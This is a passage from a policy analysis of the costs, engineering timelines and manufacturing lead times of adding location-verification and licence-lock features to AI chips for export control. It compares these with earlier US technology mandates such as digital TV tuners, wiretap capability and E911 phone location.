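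Most design teams already budget for several versions of a chip, and the first rarely goes into production, according to Wong and colleagues. A 5 per cent success rate therefore does not mean that adding a security block would cause a respin 95 per cent of the time. If the chip needs a second version anyway, engineers can correct the security block in that version at no extra mask cost. The block adds the cost of a mask set only when its fault is the sole reason for another version, or when someone finds the fault after the last planned version. Late discovery is a higher risk for security features because attackers keep looking for faults long after testing ends.

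Some fixes need only a few new masks. Designers scatter spare logic gates around a chip so that they can later repair an error by rewiring them, which changes the metal layers but not the transistors. Suppose a $40 million mask set has 60 masks, including 20 extreme ultraviolet masks that each cost six times as much as an ordinary one. An ordinary mask then costs $250,000, and a repair that changes six of them costs $1.5 million. The chipmaker still loses months while the factory makes new wafers and engineers test them.

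The number of versions varies widely between companies. SemiAnalysis reported that Intel's Ice Lake server chip needed six revisions before it shipped, and that its successor, Sapphire Rapids, had gone through 12 versions by mid-2022 and was still not ready to ship in volume. The same article described Nvidia as among the best at this stage, often finishing it in less than a year.

#### Nvidia's Blackwell mask change

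Even Nvidia sometimes has to make late fixes to its chips. It unveiled its Blackwell AI chips in March 2024 and said they would ship in the second quarter. In August, it disclosed that it had changed a GPU mask to improve the yield, the share of manufactured chips that work. According to Fierce Sensors, chief financial officer Colette Kress wrote that customers had received samples in the second quarter and that production would ramp up in the fourth.

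*Nvidia's design flaw with Blackwell AI chips now fixed, CEO says* (Gronholt-Pedersen and Mukherjee, 2024) reports that chief executive Jensen Huang later called the problem a design flaw that was "100% Nvidia's fault". The design worked, but the yield of good chips was too low. Nvidia fixed the flaw with its manufacturer, TSMC. Quartz reported that Huang said no functional changes were necessary.

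Production slipped by about two quarters from the original second-quarter date. But Fortune (2024) noted that a fourth-quarter start was still within the company's plan to begin shipping in the second half of the year, though at the late end.

Nvidia did not publish the cost of the fix, but it told investors that provisions for low-yielding Blackwell material had reduced its gross margin, according to Newsquawk's *NVIDIA (NVDA) CFO says demand for Blackwell platforms well above supply* (2024). A late fix therefore costs more than the new masks, because the company also has to write down stock made with the old ones. Fixing a faulty security block could take more work than fixing the Blackwell flaw if it required a functional change, because engineers would have to verify the affected logic again.

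### Two open security designs and the certification queue

Designing a new security block can take longer than the 18 to 36 months that *Design Conductor* gives for a whole leading-edge chip. Public dates are available for two open-source "roots of trust", circuits that store secret keys and check that a machine's firmware is genuine.

Google and several partners announced OpenTitan in November 2019. They announced the first commercially available chip in February 2024, and production manufacturing began in early 2025, a little over five years after the project was announced. OpenTitan is a complete chip as well as a design, and its developers were working out how to run an open-source hardware project across several organisations, so a chipmaker working alone might move faster.

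Caliptra is closer to what an AI chip would need, because it is a block that goes inside a larger processor. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced it in October 2022 and released version 1.0 of the design in 2024, less than two years later. That version was circuit code, so each company still had to fit it into a processor and take the processor through verification and tape-out. Work on both projects began before they were announced, so the true development times are somewhat longer.

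Caliptra is free to license, which would reduce the circuit design cost in the table above. It already handles identity and attestation, but chipmakers would need to add features to count down the time left on a licence or slow the chip. Scher and Thiergart expected new chips with stronger security to take two to five years, including the time needed for those chips to make up most of the computing stock. A block that took as long to develop as OpenTitan would take up that whole period before the first chips shipped.

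Certification may add further delay. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology and its Canadian counterpart run the Cryptographic Module Validation Program, which checks that encryption products meet a federal standard. An accredited laboratory tests the product, and officials then review the laboratory's report. In recent years, products have often waited more than a year for that review. The direct cost of certification is small compared with the engineering cost, but if exports required a certificate, sales could be delayed until the review was finished. Certification could also slow repairs, because a firmware update that changes the security functions may need a new review.

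An export rule would not have to require this certificate. The programme mainly serves federal buyers and tests whether a product implements cryptography correctly. It would not show that a chip reports its true location or that a smuggler cannot bypass the lock, so a regulator would have to arrange separate tests of both.

### The cost per chip

Chip designers usually calculate unit cost as the recurring cost of each chip plus the one-off cost divided by the number made. *Mozart* (2025), a paper on assembling chips from reusable parts, counts masks, design software, licensed blocks, test hardware and software adaptation in the one-off part. For a security feature, the formula needs another term for lost performance:

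cost per chip = E ÷ N + A × s + t + d × p

E is the one-off cost, N the number of chips made, A the added area, s the cost per unit of good silicon, t the added test cost, d the slowdown as a share of the chip's speed, and p the chip's price. The values in this example are illustrative.

| Term | Values | Cost per chip |
|---|---|---|
| One-off cost | $50 million over one million chips | $50 |
| Added area | 4 mm² at $0.50 per mm² of good silicon | $2 |
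| Added testing and key installation | $3 per chip | $3 |
| Slowdown | 1% of a $30,000 chip | $300 |
| Total | | $355 |

The area figure applies Petrie's estimate of 0.5 per cent to the largest die that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. That die measures 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 mm², so the result is about 4 mm². *CATCH* (2025), a cost model for chips built from several dies, uses $0.25 per mm² for 5-nanometre silicon and $0.29 for 3-nanometre. The example doubles the 5-nanometre figure, assuming that half the silicon is wasted.

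Newer silicon may cost more. TrendForce's *TSMC's 2nm Wafers Rumored to Soar to $30K Per Unit* (2025) gives a rumoured price of $30,000 per wafer, or about $0.42 per mm² for a standard 300-millimetre wafer. That may be too high. According to TrendForce's *Japan's Rapidus Takes on TSMC With Aggressive 2nm Pricing* (2026), the Japanese manufacturer Rapidus set a target of ¥3 million to ¥3.5 million per 2-nanometre wafer, which is $20,000 to $23,300 at 150 yen to the dollar, and described this as equal to or slightly below TSMC's price. The difference hardly matters here, because even at the higher price and with half the silicon wasted, the added area costs less than $4.

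The space can still be expensive if the die is already as large as the machines can print, because a security block then displaces computing circuits. Losing 0.5 per cent of those circuits could reduce the chip's speed by up to 0.5 per cent, which is worth $150. That loss is far larger than the price of the silicon and belongs in the slowdown term.

The $3 for testing comes from a microcontroller, a much cheaper product than an AI chip. In 2020 Infineon studied adding location tracking to a microcontroller by programming and testing it in secure rooms at a subcontractor. Erik Wood of Infineon said in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that this would have raised the price of the part from $2 to $5. The company dropped the idea and now installs a cryptographic key at its own factory. Adding $3 to the price of a $30,000 AI chip would raise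 it by only 0.01 per cent. An AI chip takes longer to test, but even ten times that amount would be a small part of the total.

#### When lost performance dominates

Lost performance costs more than the one-off engineering work when d × p is greater than E ÷ N. Dividing both sides by p, this happens when the slowdown, d, is greater than E ÷ (N × p), which is the engineering cost as a share of revenue from the chips. The table gives this threshold for a $30,000 chip.

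| One-off cost | 100,000 chips | One million chips | Five million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 0.17% | 0.017% | 0.003% |
| $50 million | 1.7% | 0.17% | 0.03% |
| $500 million | 17% | 1.7% | 0.33% |

FlexHEG's encryption would use between 0.5 and 11 per cent of an H100's computing power. If Nvidia made a million of the chips, even the low end of that range would be worth more than a $50 million engineering cost. By contrast, a location check that stopped the chip for one second every day would use about 0.001 per cent of its computing power, worth 35 cents on a $30,000 chip.

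Multiplying the slowdown by the price gives the correct loss only if a chip's value is proportional to its speed. The loss is smaller if the chip often sits idle. It is larger if the owner is short of electricity or floor space, because a slower chip uses as much of both as a fast one.

The formula also shows when a separate export version is cheaper. Suppose a designer makes one million chips and exports 200,000. Putting the feature in all of them costs $50 million in engineering, plus $300 million in lost performance if it slows each chip by 1 per cent, for a total of $350 million. A separate export version needs its own $40 million mask set, but only the exported chips lose performance. That loss is $60 million, which brings the total to $150 million. Without any slowdown, the common version is cheaper, at $50 million against $90 million. The two options cost the same at a slowdown of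 about 0.17 per cent. A designer might avoid the choice by putting the circuit in every chip and permanently disabling it in those sold at home.

The formula omits delay, which can matter as much as a slowdown. If a company's cost of capital is 10 per cent a year, postponing a $30,000 sale by one month costs it about $250. NVIDIA reported data-centre revenue of $89.0 billion for its quarter to July 2026, or $50 million in little more than an hour. Wong and colleagues wrote that even a three-month delay to a new chip means billions of dollars. A chipmaker therefore has good reason to worry more about whether a security block will delay the rest of the chip than about what the block costs to design.

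### A firmware team

For a firmware feature, the area term is zero and the one-off cost is almost entirely salaries. Suppose a chipmaker assigns six engineers to write the firmware and six to test it, for a year. At $400,000 per engineer-year, those 12 engineer-years cost $4.8 million. If four engineers then maintain the firmware for five years, that adds 20 engineer-years and $8 million. The total is 32 engineer-years and $12.8 million, or $12.80 a chip over one million chips. At the same rate, the IAPS researchers' figure of under $1 million would pay for at most 2.5 engineer-years, less than a tenth of that total.

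Customers' security practices could add to the work. Many leading AI developers are trying to protect their systems by disconnecting them from outside networks, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* recommends that security mechanisms allow for this where possible. A disconnected chip cannot answer a landmark server, so the firmware team would have to build and test a second way of checking the chip, such as a licence that staff carry in on a storage device.

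Firmware that can halt a chip needs more testing than a location check, partly because a faulty version might prevent the chip from receiving the update that fixes it. If the extra testing required twelve testers instead of six, the first year would cost $7.2 million instead of $4.8 million, still less than a quarter of the estimate for a new circuit.

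## Manufacturing lead times and the date a feature takes effect

Once engineers have finished a chip design, factories need several more months to turn it into working servers. Customers may wait much longer because many others ordered first. The manufacturing time delays any feature that needs new silicon, but the queue usually does not add to that delay, because a chipmaker can build the new version with the wafers, memory and packaging it reserved for the old one.

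### From finished design to working data centre

Nvidia and many other AI chip designers depend on TSMC, which had 70.4 per cent of the contract chipmaking market in the last quarter of 2025, according to TrendForce (2026). As a rule of thumb, processing a wafer takes one to one and a half days per mask, so a wafer that needs 60 masks takes 60 to 90 days, and one that needs 80 takes up to 120. A factory can rush a small batch of test chips, but not volume production.

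While the processor is being made, memory makers produce high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that sit beside it. This can take as long as making the processor. Adding a security circuit to the processor does not change the memory, so the chipmaker can still use the memory it has already ordered.

TSMC or a specialist firm then mounts the processor and memory on a shared silicon base, a process TSMC calls CoWoS, and tests the result. Server makers put the packaged chips on boards, build the boards into racks and test everything again. Air freight takes only days.

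Installation time depends on the buyer. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the largest cloud companies brought Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems into production in about a month, half the time the previous generation took. The drug company Eli Lilly's cluster of just over 1,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs took four months to assemble, according to Nvidia's sustainability report.

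### Production time and queues

Observers disagree about which stage is scarcest. SemiAnalysis described TSMC's 3-nanometre wafer capacity as one of the biggest constraints on AI companies in 2026. TweakTown's *TSMC can't keep up with AI chip demand* describes packaging as significantly tighter than wafer production. CIO Dive reported that Nvidia expects the memory shortage to last until the end of its 2028 fiscal year, in January 2028. An AI chip needs wafers, packaging and memory, so the scarcest of the three limits output, and relieving one shortage may only leave output limited by another.

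Suppliers are expanding quickly, but TSMC's chief executive expects shortages until 2027 and perhaps beyond, partly because a new factory takes years to build. TrendForce put TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity at around 130,000 wafers a month in early 2026 and 160,000 to 175,000 in the second quarter. In August, TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026) reported that it could reach 180,000 early in the fourth quarter. Packaging capacity is growing by 80 per cent a year through 2027, according to Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one*. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* reported that Nvidia has also made a deal worth nearly $3 billion with the packaging firm Amkor.

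The times below for installation come from the two examples above. The others are rules of thumb.

| Stage | Time for one batch | Supply in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer processing | 2 to 4 months | 3-nanometre capacity up by about 38% from early 2026 to early in the fourth quarter, if TSMC met its target |
| High-bandwidth memory | In parallel with the wafers | Short until about January 2028 |
| Packaging and testing | 1 to 2 months | Capacity growing by 80% a year but still tight |
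| Server assembly and shipping | 1 to 2 months | Complex systems have delayed some production |
| Installation | 1 to 4 months | Power and buildings are scarce in places |

Nvidia's accounts help separate production time from time spent in the queue. Inventory is what the company already holds, from raw materials to finished products, while supply commitments are what it has agreed to buy later. The October 2025 figures come from Boardroom Alpha, the January commitments from Fortune (2026), and the rest from Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* and its quarterly report to regulators.

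| End of quarter | Inventory | Supply commitments |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $19.8 billion | $50.3 billion |
| January 2026 | $21.4 billion | $95.2 billion |
| April 2026 | $25.8 billion | $119 billion |
| July 2026 | $31.6 billion | $279 billion |

By October 2026 the commitments had reached $390 billion, nearly eight times the figure a year earlier, while quarterly revenue had only doubled.

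Nvidia held its stock for an average of 119 days in the quarter to July 2026. This figure is its inventory of $31.6 billion divided by the daily cost of the goods it sold, which totaled $24.1 billion over 91 days. Raw materials account for about 43 of those 119 days, unfinished products for 51 and finished products for 26. The same calculation for the quarter to October 2025, using the revenue and profit margin that Hardwareluxx reports, also gives about 119 days.

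Nvidia's production pipeline therefore did not get noticeably longer, even though the company was reserving supplies much further ahead. The 119 days only approximate the time it takes to make one chip. They probably leave out much of the wafer processing, because a foundry normally owns the wafers until it delivers them. They also include stock that Nvidia deliberately built up before launching Vera Rubin.

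Customers face a much longer wait for chips than the chips take to make. Nvidia (2026) reports that in August 2026 Amazon's cloud division agreed to deploy two million more Nvidia GPUs between then and the quarter ending in July 2028. The deliveries are planned over two years, but none of the chips takes that long to make.

The queue would delay a security feature if the feature needed more of something scarce, such as a larger package or a separate chip on every board. A new version of the same processor would mostly use supplies that Nvidia has already reserved. Nvidia's commitments are mainly for memory and manufacturing capacity, and they cover current and future designs. The company can change some of them before placing firm orders, sometimes at a cost.

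### Three routes against three deadlines

Suppose a law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and a chipmaker starts work that day on a clear specification. The table adds up the months until the chipmaker can export its first compliant chips in volume. The ranges are illustrative and based on the manufacturing times above, the published estimates for firmware, and the time Nvidia usually spends testing new chips.

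| Stage | Software or firmware update | New circuit in a design not yet taped out | New circuit in a chip already in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and checking | 6 to 12 | 6 to 18 | 6 to 18 |
| First wafers and packaging | None | 3 to 5 | 3 to 5 |
| Testing the first chips | None | 6 to 12 | 3 to 9 |
| Volume production and shipping | None | 4 to 8 | 4 to 8 |
| Total months | 6 to 12 | 19 to 43 | 16 to 40 |
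| First compliant exports | July 2027 to January 2028 | August 2028 to August 2030 | May 2028 to May 2030 |

The six-month estimate for a new circuit depends on the chipmaker being able to adapt an existing design, such as Caliptra. Testing takes less time for a chip already in production because the engineers know the rest of the chip well.

| Deadline | Software or firmware update | New circuit in a design not yet taped out | New circuit in a chip already in production |
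|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days (30 June 2027) | Only with a head start | No | No |
| One year (1 January 2028) | Yes, if nothing slips | No | No |
| Two years (1 January 2029) | Yes | Only if most stages go quickly | Only if most stages go quickly |

Nvidia has a head start on firmware because Fleet Intelligence is already in use. It could also have had a head start on hardware, because a chipmaker that began designing a circuit in May 2025, when Senator Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, would have had 19 months by December 2026.

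Adding a circuit costs less while a chip is still being designed, but the circuit has to be ready when the rest of the chip is. It is already too late for Vera Rubin, since Nvidia began production shipments in the quarter to October 2026. A later generation, Feynman, is a better candidate. Borecraft reported that TSMC is preparing a packaging site for it, and TrendForce reported that Nvidia is also lining up TSMC's forthcoming A16 process for a future chip. If the security circuit missed that chip's tape-out, Nvidia would have to delay the whole product or wait for the next one. Blackwell's production ramp and Rubin's first production shipments were seven quarters apart, so waiting could add about 21 months.

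Changing a chip already in production looks slightly faster in the table but would seldom be worthwhile. A revised Rubin could appear in May 2028 at the earliest, 19 to 21 months after the original began shipping. Rubin's successor would be due at about the same time if Nvidia kept to the same interval between generations. Nvidia would have paid for a new mask set and tied up its engineers for a product near the end of its life.

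Small repairs, such as Nvidia's change to a Blackwell mask, are much quicker. A similar repair might activate or correct a security circuit already on the chip, but there would be no room to add a complete one.

The calendar also depends on chipmakers knowing from the first day what to build. Under the June 2026 text, stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory for about four years, which is longer than the slowest route in the table. But if the Commerce Department published the technical requirements only near the end of that period, chipmakers would have little time left to meet them.

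### Do architectural changes take two to three years?

Transformer reported that critics of the 180-day deadline say architectural changes would take two to three years. That is a fair estimate for new silicon, since the middle of the range for an unfinished design is 31 months and the fastest case takes more than a year and a half.

Manufacturing takes only 7 to 13 of those months. Designing the circuit, checking it and testing the first chips take up most of the rest, so priority at the factory would save little time. Using a ready-made design or starting early would save more.

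Chip companies work on several generations at once, so a company can release a new chip every 21 months even if each one takes three years to develop. The 21 months between Blackwell and Rubin therefore do not show that Nvidia can design a new architecture in under two years.

The two-to-three-year figure is a good argument against a short deadline for features that need new circuits. Pings may need only new firmware, so the figure is a poor argument against a short deadline for them. It also covers only the time until the first new chips ship, and by then data centres will have installed many more of the old chips.

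### What happens to stock and orders

A rule that applies at export affects chips based on when they cross a border, regardless of when they were made or ordered. Chips in a warehouse when the rule takes effect would need the feature before they could be exported. This is a minor problem if the feature is firmware, since the chipmaker can update its stock or require the customer to install the update. Finished chips that lack a required circuit could never be exported without an exemption.

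At the end of July 2026, Nvidia held finished goods that had cost it $6.9 billion. The cost of its products was about 25 per cent of its revenue, so the goods might have sold for $27 billion. It is unclear how much of that stock would have gone abroad. Nvidia reported that customers with headquarters outside the United States provided 38 per cent of its revenue in that quarter, but a Taiwanese server maker, for example, may be filling an order for a data centre in Texas.

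Nvidia would probably lose little on old-version chips while demand exceeds supply, because it could sell them to American customers, whom the June text does not cover. The $4.5 billion charge on the H20, a chip made for China, is a worse case because that rule came without a year's notice. With that much notice, a company that holds about four months of stock could sell most of its old chips before the rule began. Exports would be seriously interrupted only if the deadline passed before the new circuit was ready. If the deadline were one year away and the project took 19 months, the company would have nothing to export for seven months.

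Orders are harder to handle because they extend so far ahead. If regulators exempted every chip ordered before the rule, a two-year purchase like Amazon's could remain exempt for most of its term, and other buyers would have a reason to order early. An exemption based on the date of manufacture would be shorter and harder to exploit. Buyers could still stockpile old chips abroad before the deadline, but the June text would still cover a distributor that later resold them.

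Nvidia might have to absorb the extra cost of a security feature on orders it has already accepted. According to Tom's Hardware, the company has been paying higher component costs itself to honour agreed prices, and it expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8 per cent to 71 or 72 per cent as a result. It plans to revise its prices in fiscal 2028. If a security feature cost a few hundred dollars a chip, Nvidia could similarly pay for it at first and pass the cost on to customers later.

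Where a government inspects a chip can matter more than the inspection itself. From February 2026 the United States licensed Nvidia to sell small numbers of H200 chips to particular customers in China, on condition that the chips were first inspected in the United States. Bringing them into the country made them subject to a 25 per cent tariff, which Nvidia could not pass on. On a $30,000 chip, a tariff on the full price would be $7,500, about 21 times the $355 in the earlier example of a security circuit that slows a chip by 1 per cent. The inspection rule needed no new silicon and took effect at once. The rule was probably not the main reason sales stayed low, because the Chinese government was also restricting them. Eastland reported that by December Nvidia had stopped selling the licensed H200s.

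### How quickly new chips outnumber old ones

Old chips soon become a small part of the total, because the world is adding computing power so fast. Suppose total capacity is K on the day a feature starts shipping and grows by a factor of g each year. After t years the total is K × gᵗ. At most K of that can come from older chips, so the share built since the feature's start is at least:

share = 1 − g^(−t)

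The share is higher if owners retire old chips. The best current estimate of g comes from Epoch AI's Jason Li, who found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that total computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6. The estimate covers all AI chips sold to date and compares the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026).

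| Yearly growth in total capacity | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (an illustrative slowdown) | 33% | 56% | 70% |
| 2 times | 50% | 75% | 87.5% |
| 2.6 times (Epoch AI's current figure) | 62% | 85% | 94% |
| 3.3 times (Epoch AI's earlier figure) | 70% | 91% | 97% |

The earlier figure comes from Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, which averages growth since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by Epoch AI's Josh You, gives a third estimate, of about 2.5 times a year since 2024. This estimate measures the capacity sold each quarter rather than the total, but the two grow at similar rates when growth is steady. Growth may be slowing further, though Epoch AI cautions that the evidence is not statistically significant and that the apparent slowdown may reflect a lull between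 chip generations.

Li's figure of 4.6 times measures growth in the number of requests from AI agents that the chips could serve at once. It would put the new share at 78 per cent after one year. The 2.6 figure is a safer basis for a forecast, because much of the growth Li measured came from a single change of generation. In Epoch AI's model, a GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200, but Vera Rubin has only about 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300.

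The number of chips probably grows more slowly than their computing power, since each generation is faster. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped about 65 per cent more of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while their total computing power doubled. Packaging capacity, which limits how many AI chips factories can finish, is growing by 80 per cent a year. The row for doubling may therefore be more realistic for a regulator that has to check every chip.

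A larger error comes from assuming that every new chip has the feature. Nvidia plans to keep shipping Blackwell alongside the newer Rubin. Nvidia called Rubin the fastest product launch in its history, but in its first quarter of production shipments Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion of the company's $107.6 billion data-centre revenue, less than a fifth. If only half of the capacity added in a year had the feature, coverage after that year would be 31 per cent instead of 62. An export rule could prevent this shortfall in chips sold abroad by banning the old version, but it would not affect sales inside the United States.

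At the current rate given by Epoch AI, new chips take about nine months to make up half of total capacity and 29 months to reach 90 per cent. If a new circuit first takes 19 to 43 months, chips with the feature would make up half of capacity about two and a half to four and a half years after the law, and 90 per cent after four to six years. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* mentions that chips also take time to go into service after a sale.

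Updates to installed chips change the calculation, because coverage no longer starts at zero. If owners install an update on a share u of the old chips, and every new chip has the feature, then:

coverage = 1 − (1 − u) × g^(−t)

If 60 per cent of old chips are updated and the total number of chips grows 2.6 times a year, coverage is 60 per cent on the first day, 85 per cent after one year and 94 per cent after two. A feature that requires new silicon would take at least 19 months to develop, and then two years of shipments to reach 85 per cent.

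Owners may not install an update that quickly. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, cites Epoch AI figures showing about 20 million AI chips in data centres in August 2026. CBS News reported in November that 100,000 GPUs were using Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service, about 0.5 per cent of that total. However, the total includes other companies' chips, and Nvidia had only just made the service compulsory for some customers. Smugglers have the strongest reason to refuse an update, so most of the chips that a regulator is trying to find would probably not have it.

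## Earlier technology mandates: forecast and actual costs

No law has yet required anyone to build a location check or a lock into an AI chip. Earlier technology mandates can help check the forecasts, because industry and government also argued about their cost and timing. Four American mandates resemble the proposals for AI chips: digital tuners in television sets, wiretap capability in telephone networks, location of mobile phones that call emergency services, and anti-theft locks on smartphones. Only the tuner mandate has public figures for both its forecast and later costs. The final costs of the other three are unknown, but their deadlines and delays are still useful for judging forecasts of development time.

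### Digital tuners in television sets

In August 2002 the Federal Communications Commission ordered manufacturers to put digital tuners in new televisions. Congress wanted stations to stop analogue broadcasting by the end of 2006, but hardly anyone could receive the digital signals. Americans bought about 200,000 digital tuners in 2001, enough for 0.2 per cent of households.

The FCC (2002) collected forecasts from supporters and opponents of the mandate. Both sides roughly agreed that a tuner would initially add about $200 to the price of a set, but they disagreed about how far that added cost would fall.

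| Forecaster | Extra cost at first | Extra cost later |
|---|---|---|
| Arthur D. Little, consultants to the broadcasters | $169 to $180 | $15 to $16 by 2006 |
| Motorola, which had designed a tuner module | About $200 | About $50 by 2006 |
| Thomson, a television maker | $250, before the retail markup | About $75 by 2007 or 2008 |
| Consumer Electronics Association (CEA), the manufacturers' trade group | $200 | $200 "for the foreseeable future" |

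The CEA warned that a tuner would double or triple the price of sets with screens of 20 inches or less, which made up 40 per cent of sales. It then sued to overturn the order. The television makers Thomson and Zenith criticised the lawsuit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Suit Seeks to Block Digital TV Rule*, though Zenith collected a licence fee on digital tuners.

The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the order in *Consumer Electronics Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2003). The judges called the FCC's treatment of the cost estimates "hardly a model of thorough consideration". But they accepted its reliance on manufacturers' prediction of $50 to $75, partly because the CEA had offered no evidence that the price would stay at $200.

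The price later fell below $200. In June 2005 the chipmaker Zoran told the FCC that a tuner would add $80 to $100 at retail, and that this would fall sharply with volume, according to the FCC's *DTV Tuner Requirements* (2005). HDTV Magazine's *FCC to Investigate DTV Licensing Fees* (2009) reported that by March 2009 shops were selling complete converter boxes, which let an old television show digital broadcasts, for $50 or less. In TV Technology's *Beware of the trolls*, the research consultant Myra Moore put the patent fees on each box at $11 to $12, or 39 per cent of its cost. The whole box therefore cost about $28 to $31.

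The cost of a box gives a rough ceiling for the cost of a built-in tuner, because a box also needs a case, a power supply and a remote control, which a television already has. Without patent fees, the box cost $17 to $19. The fees on a television are disputed. *The FCC's ATSC Tuner Rules Are No Longer Economically Necessary* (Furchtgott-Roth, 2015) gives the fee for the main patent pool as $5 a set, while a coalition founded by two television brands claimed that fees came to $20 to $30. Adding those fees and the 25 per cent retail markup that Thomson assumed gives a ceiling of about $28 to $61.

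Motorola's forecast of $50 falls within that range, and Thomson's $75 was somewhat high. The broadcasters' $16 may have been too low, but an upper limit on the actual cost isn't enough to tell. The CEA's $200 was more than three times too high. These comparisons are approximate because converter boxes gave only a standard-definition picture, and a tuner for a high-definition set may have cost more.

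Manufacturers also seem to have kept to the timetable. The order covered half of the largest sets from July 2004 and extended to the smallest in July 2007, according to the Federal Register (2002). The FCC started with large sets because the tuner was a smaller share of their price. The first deadline gave manufacturers 23 months, longer than the standard 18-month cycle Thomson described for introducing new electronics.

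The FCC later moved the final deadline to an earlier date, March 2007. It had proposed December 2006, but manufacturers replied that small sets needed a different tuner and that design, parts supply, production and distribution had to happen in sequence. The FCC accepted that argument (Federal Register, 2005). It did not publish a date on which every manufacturer had complied, but it was unlikely to have chosen an earlier deadline if most of the industry had been running late.

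Even a small cost per set added up across millions of sales. Harold Furchtgott-Roth, a former FCC commissioner who had opposed the mandate, estimated that by 2014 people who never used their tuners were paying $351 million to $1.07 billion a year for them. He assumed a price of $15 to $35 per tuner and sales of 36 million sets a year. The government also set aside $1.5 billion for coupons towards converter boxes, according to *Digital Television Transition* (2008) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Forecasts of the cost per television did not include that money.

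The CEA, now the Consumer Technology Association, is making a similar case against a mandate for the next generation of tuners. The Consumer Technology Association (2026) told the FCC that more than 80 per cent of households would pay for a tuner they do not use. NewscastStudio's *CTA urges FCC to reject ATSC 3.0 tuner mandate in new filing* (2026) reports that the association surveyed shop prices in March 2025 and found that 55-inch sets with only the old tuner cost $520 on average. NewscastStudio's *Six industry groups tell FCC to reject NAB's ATSC 3.0 transition plan* reports that similar sets with the new tuner cost $157 more, a difference of 30 per cent. The 2002 forecast went wrong by assuming that an early price would last, and this difference reflects today's sales volumes. Sets with the new tuner may also have other features that raise the price.

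### Wiretap capability in telephone networks

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 required telephone companies to make their networks capable of court-ordered wiretaps. Congress authorised $500 million to reimburse them for modifying equipment installed by 1 January 1995. The companies generally had to pay for modifications to newer equipment themselves.

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) gave telecommunications companies until October 1998 to comply, but they did not know exactly what to build. In April 1996, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had still not settled its requirements, according to GAO's *Status of CALEA Implementation* (1996). In March 1998, seven months before the deadline, the companies and the FBI were still arguing about which capabilities the law required. The companies had modified no equipment and the FBI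 had paid them nothing, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006).

The FCC extended the deadline to June 2000 and set later deadlines for some functions. The audit report *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2004) found that deployment remained significantly delayed more than nine years after the Act passed. By then the FBI had paid or committed about $450 million for manufacturers to help the telephone companies comply.

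The total cost of the mandate is unknown. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General reported in 2006 that neither the FBI nor the FCC knew what share of equipment complied, because they did not know how many companies the law covered. The auditors could not tell from the FBI's cost records whether its spending was reasonable. The $500 million was a limit on reimbursement and covered only older equipment, so it is not a useful forecast to compare with actual costs.

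The DOJ Office of the Inspector General (2008) reported that the FBI negotiated software licences for substantially less than the manufacturers first proposed. A company's opening price for a feature that the government will pay for may therefore be well above what it would accept.

The Chip Security Act could lead to a similar argument over requirements. Its June 2026 text sets a standard of "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted a chip and leaves the details to a later rule. If the Commerce Department and the chipmakers disagree about what that phrase means, firmware that takes six months to write could arrive years late.

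### Locating mobile phones in emergencies

In 1996 the FCC ordered mobile phone companies to help emergency call centres locate callers. The companies had to supply the caller's number and the location of the mast that received the call by April 1998, and start supplying a more precise location from October 2001. Members at a 2001 U.S. House of Representatives hearing heard that handset-based systems should locate 67 per cent of calls to within 50 metres and 95 per cent to within 150 metres.

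The companies could put the technology in the handset, the network or both (FCC, 2003). Even so, the FCC had to relax its rules before the deadline. It lowered its target from all of a company's handsets to 95 per cent, according to its *Request for waiver of E911 Phase II regulations*. It also let VoiceStream begin with a system that located 67 per cent of calls only to within 1,000 metres. The FCC then waived the October 2001 deadline and gave each national company its own schedule, RCR Wireless reported. Small companies had until at least September 2003, according to the FCC.

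Call centres needed new equipment to receive a phone's location, and many depended on state or local governments to pay for it. GAO's *Uneven Implementation of Wireless Enhanced 911* found that only 18 per cent of call centres had the precise service in November 2003. Nextgov's *GAO: States implement E911 at varying levels* (2006) reported that 57 per cent could see a caller's location by March 2006, more than four years after the original deadline, but only 10 of the 44 states that answered GAO's survey had finished the work statewide.

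Some companies had been averaging their accuracy over very large areas, which could hide poor results in particular places. The FCC (2010) tightened the requirement by making them meet the standard within each county or each call centre's area. A company that had correctly budgeted for the 2001 rule would therefore still have underestimated its eventual costs.

GAO reported in 2003 that deploying wireless E911 would cost more than $8 billion over the next five years, shared among phone companies, states and local governments. No later total exists for comparison. Most states required phone companies to charge customers 20 cents to $3 a month towards the work, but those charges don't measure what the work cost. Official forecasts are scarce partly because the law did not require the FCC to prepare a cost-benefit analysis, a point GAO's *Wireless E911 Location Accuracy Requirements* (2008)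 made about a later accuracy rule.

Location verification for AI chips also depends on organisations other than the chipmaker. Even if a chipmaker finished its firmware on time, the landmark servers might not be running, or BIS might have too few staff to investigate failed checks. However, one organisation could run all the servers, whereas emergency location depended on thousands of call centres with separate budgets.

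### Anti-theft locks on smartphones

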